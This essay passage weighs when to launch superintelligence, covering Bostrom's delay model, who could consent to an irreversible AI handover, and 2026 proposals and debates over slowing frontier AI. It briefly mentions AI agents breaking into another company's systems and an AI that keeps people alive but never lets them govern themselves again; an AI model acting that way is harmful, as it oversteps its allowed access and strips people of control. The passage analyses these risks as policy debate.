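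In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research would speed up once developers had the finished system to study, then slow down as they ran out of easy problems. This favours moving quickly until a superintelligence is ready to launch, then pausing for months or a few years before launching it. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models safety tests, and finds that people should then launch if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of choosing a date in advance. As in the option-value argument, the pause is worth having because people can act on what they learn.

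Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. When he allows for this caution, the best delays get longer, but most are still modest.

The model's definition of success is a bigger problem for anyone worried about irreversible succession. An AI that kept everyone healthy for 1,400 years and never let them govern themselves again would count as a success, unless someone gave those years a lower value. The model also counts only people alive now. If future generations matter as much, a delay of decades could be justified, because extinction would prevent all their lives. Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he appears to have replied that he wouldn't endorse the narrower perspective all things considered.

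Successionists might answer that conscious machines could replace the lost generations, which would weaken the case for a long delay. But most people want humanity itself to continue, as well as wanting long lives for themselves, and counting only their remaining years ignores the first wish.

Other writers on timing reach less permissive conclusions. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take, and worried that it would be rational for selfish actors who valued their own survival to accept even more. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, fears that the race to superintelligence may kill him before he is 65, and calls accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent.

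A delay could also become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom compares the launch to stepping into cold water. A swimmer who thinks "not today" may think the same tomorrow, and the people in charge might likewise keep postponing a launch forever. He admits that competition would probably prevent this unless one body controlled the decision.

### Who could consent on behalf of humanity

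A heart patient decides about his own operation, but nobody could launch a superintelligence for the sick alone, so the healthy would share the risk whether or not they agreed to it. Bostrom accepts that no single date suits everyone, because the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and the young and comfortable have more to lose.

If the launch needed everyone's consent, any one of eight billion people could stop it. Not everyone would consent to a delay either, because some dying patients would object. So people would need some way to decide for those who disagree.

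Democracies normally decide by majority vote, which is acceptable partly because the losers can try again. If a parliament hands its ministries to AI but keeps the right to cancel, opponents can campaign to cancel. If the handover is irreversible, they lose that chance, and so do people who aren't born yet. Many constitutions require more than a bare majority for an amendment, even though a later amendment can undo it. The case for that requirement is stronger when no later vote could undo the change. A decision to wait another year doesn't need so high a bar, since voters can reconsider it the next year, although those who die in the meantime cannot.

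Elected governments already make some irreversible decisions, such as flooding a valley to build a dam. But voters give a parliament power for only a few years, and it would be odd if that power included the right to abolish elections forever. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people shouldn't be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. A parliament that made humans permanently dependent on an AI would be giving up other people's freedom as well as its own members'.

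Paul's work also suggests that people can't give fully informed consent to a life they can't imagine. A successor couldn't make up for this by asking them afterwards if it had influenced what they wanted. People can more easily understand a limited trial, such as AI running one tax office for five years. Their consent to the trial wouldn't cover a permanent handover, but the trial would give them some experience on which to base the next decision.

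Very few people have a say at present. Companies decide what to build, and the American and Chinese governments could do the most to restrain them. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that neither government intends to slow down and that the rest of the world is not part of the conversation. According to Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is too slow. Four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. But Americans are about 4% of humanity, and these figures don't show whether they think AI should ever take over.

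### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

In their July 2026 letter, AI company employees asked the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier". The economics writer James Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #43*, had doubted that governments or profit-seeking companies would slow AI down, but he took the letter as a sign that companies recognised a collective action problem, in which each would slow down only if the others did too.

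In September the head of one of those companies made the case himself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, though he expected progress still to seem fast. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, he had two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face suggested what more capable agents might do. He proposed three steps:

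- each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access like that of its employees;
- companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety work. By Bostrom's figures, between 60 and 125 million people would die in that time, though AI wouldn't have saved all of them. Amodei is well aware that some people would die waiting for cures. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

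Sam Altman agreed and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk also backed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about AI systems that help build their successors inside a company.

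Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia resisted the proposal, according to The Brussels Times, and so did the US and Chinese governments. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump replied, "whoever wins AI wins". China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering. Beijing had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei had combined the slowdown with tighter controls on chip exports, meant to keep the democracies ahead.

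Some American conservatives suspected a commercial motive. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued in October that expensive rules would crush small competitors, and questioned how independent the evaluators could be when Anthropic was paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) recalled that in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears that now look exaggerated.

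Safety rules with high fixed costs could well protect large companies. But a speed limit on the most advanced models would restrain the leading companies first and might help others catch up. The GPT-2 episode is a good reason to ask for evidence, but there was more evidence in 2026, because AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

Many opponents of an American AI slowdown fear that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If that is right,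 the competition argument against slowing down alone is weaker than it looks, at least for the leading country.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which set out principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the main proposals. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and the government could block models that independent testers found unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei said that Anthropic had already delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

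The waiting period resembles the late, short pause that Bostrom recommends. It would give evaluators time to study a finished system before it helped build the next one. Its value would depend on whether two or three months of tests could reveal a serious fault, and whether the government would use its power to block the model.

Amodei still calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders want Congress to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A permanent ban would be easier to reverse than a superintelligence, because a later Congress could repeal it. But repeal wouldn't help anyone who had already died of a disease that AI could have cured. Bostrom lists other ways restrictions could backfire. Restrictions might push development into secret or military projects, or better chips and algorithms might accumulate during a pause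 and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate", so encouraging others to copy them doesn't justify Anthropic joining the race. OpenAI has suggested measuring progress by how well its basic models predict text, so that everyone could see how fast frontier AI was advancing. By late November it had released another flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

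The November elections made legislation more likely. Wiblin reports that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, or 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections and rules against model theft, have a better chance.

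By early December the debate had turned to AI succession. Critics accused Anthropic of planning to hand the future over to AI, and Amodei replied at length. Mowshowitz, who opposes a handover, writes in *AI #197* that strong forces would push towards one once a superintelligence existed, even if its developers had given it the right goals. He thinks it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build a superintelligence without a good plan for what would happen afterwards. A delay of 90 days or two years would help with this only if people used it to make such a plan.
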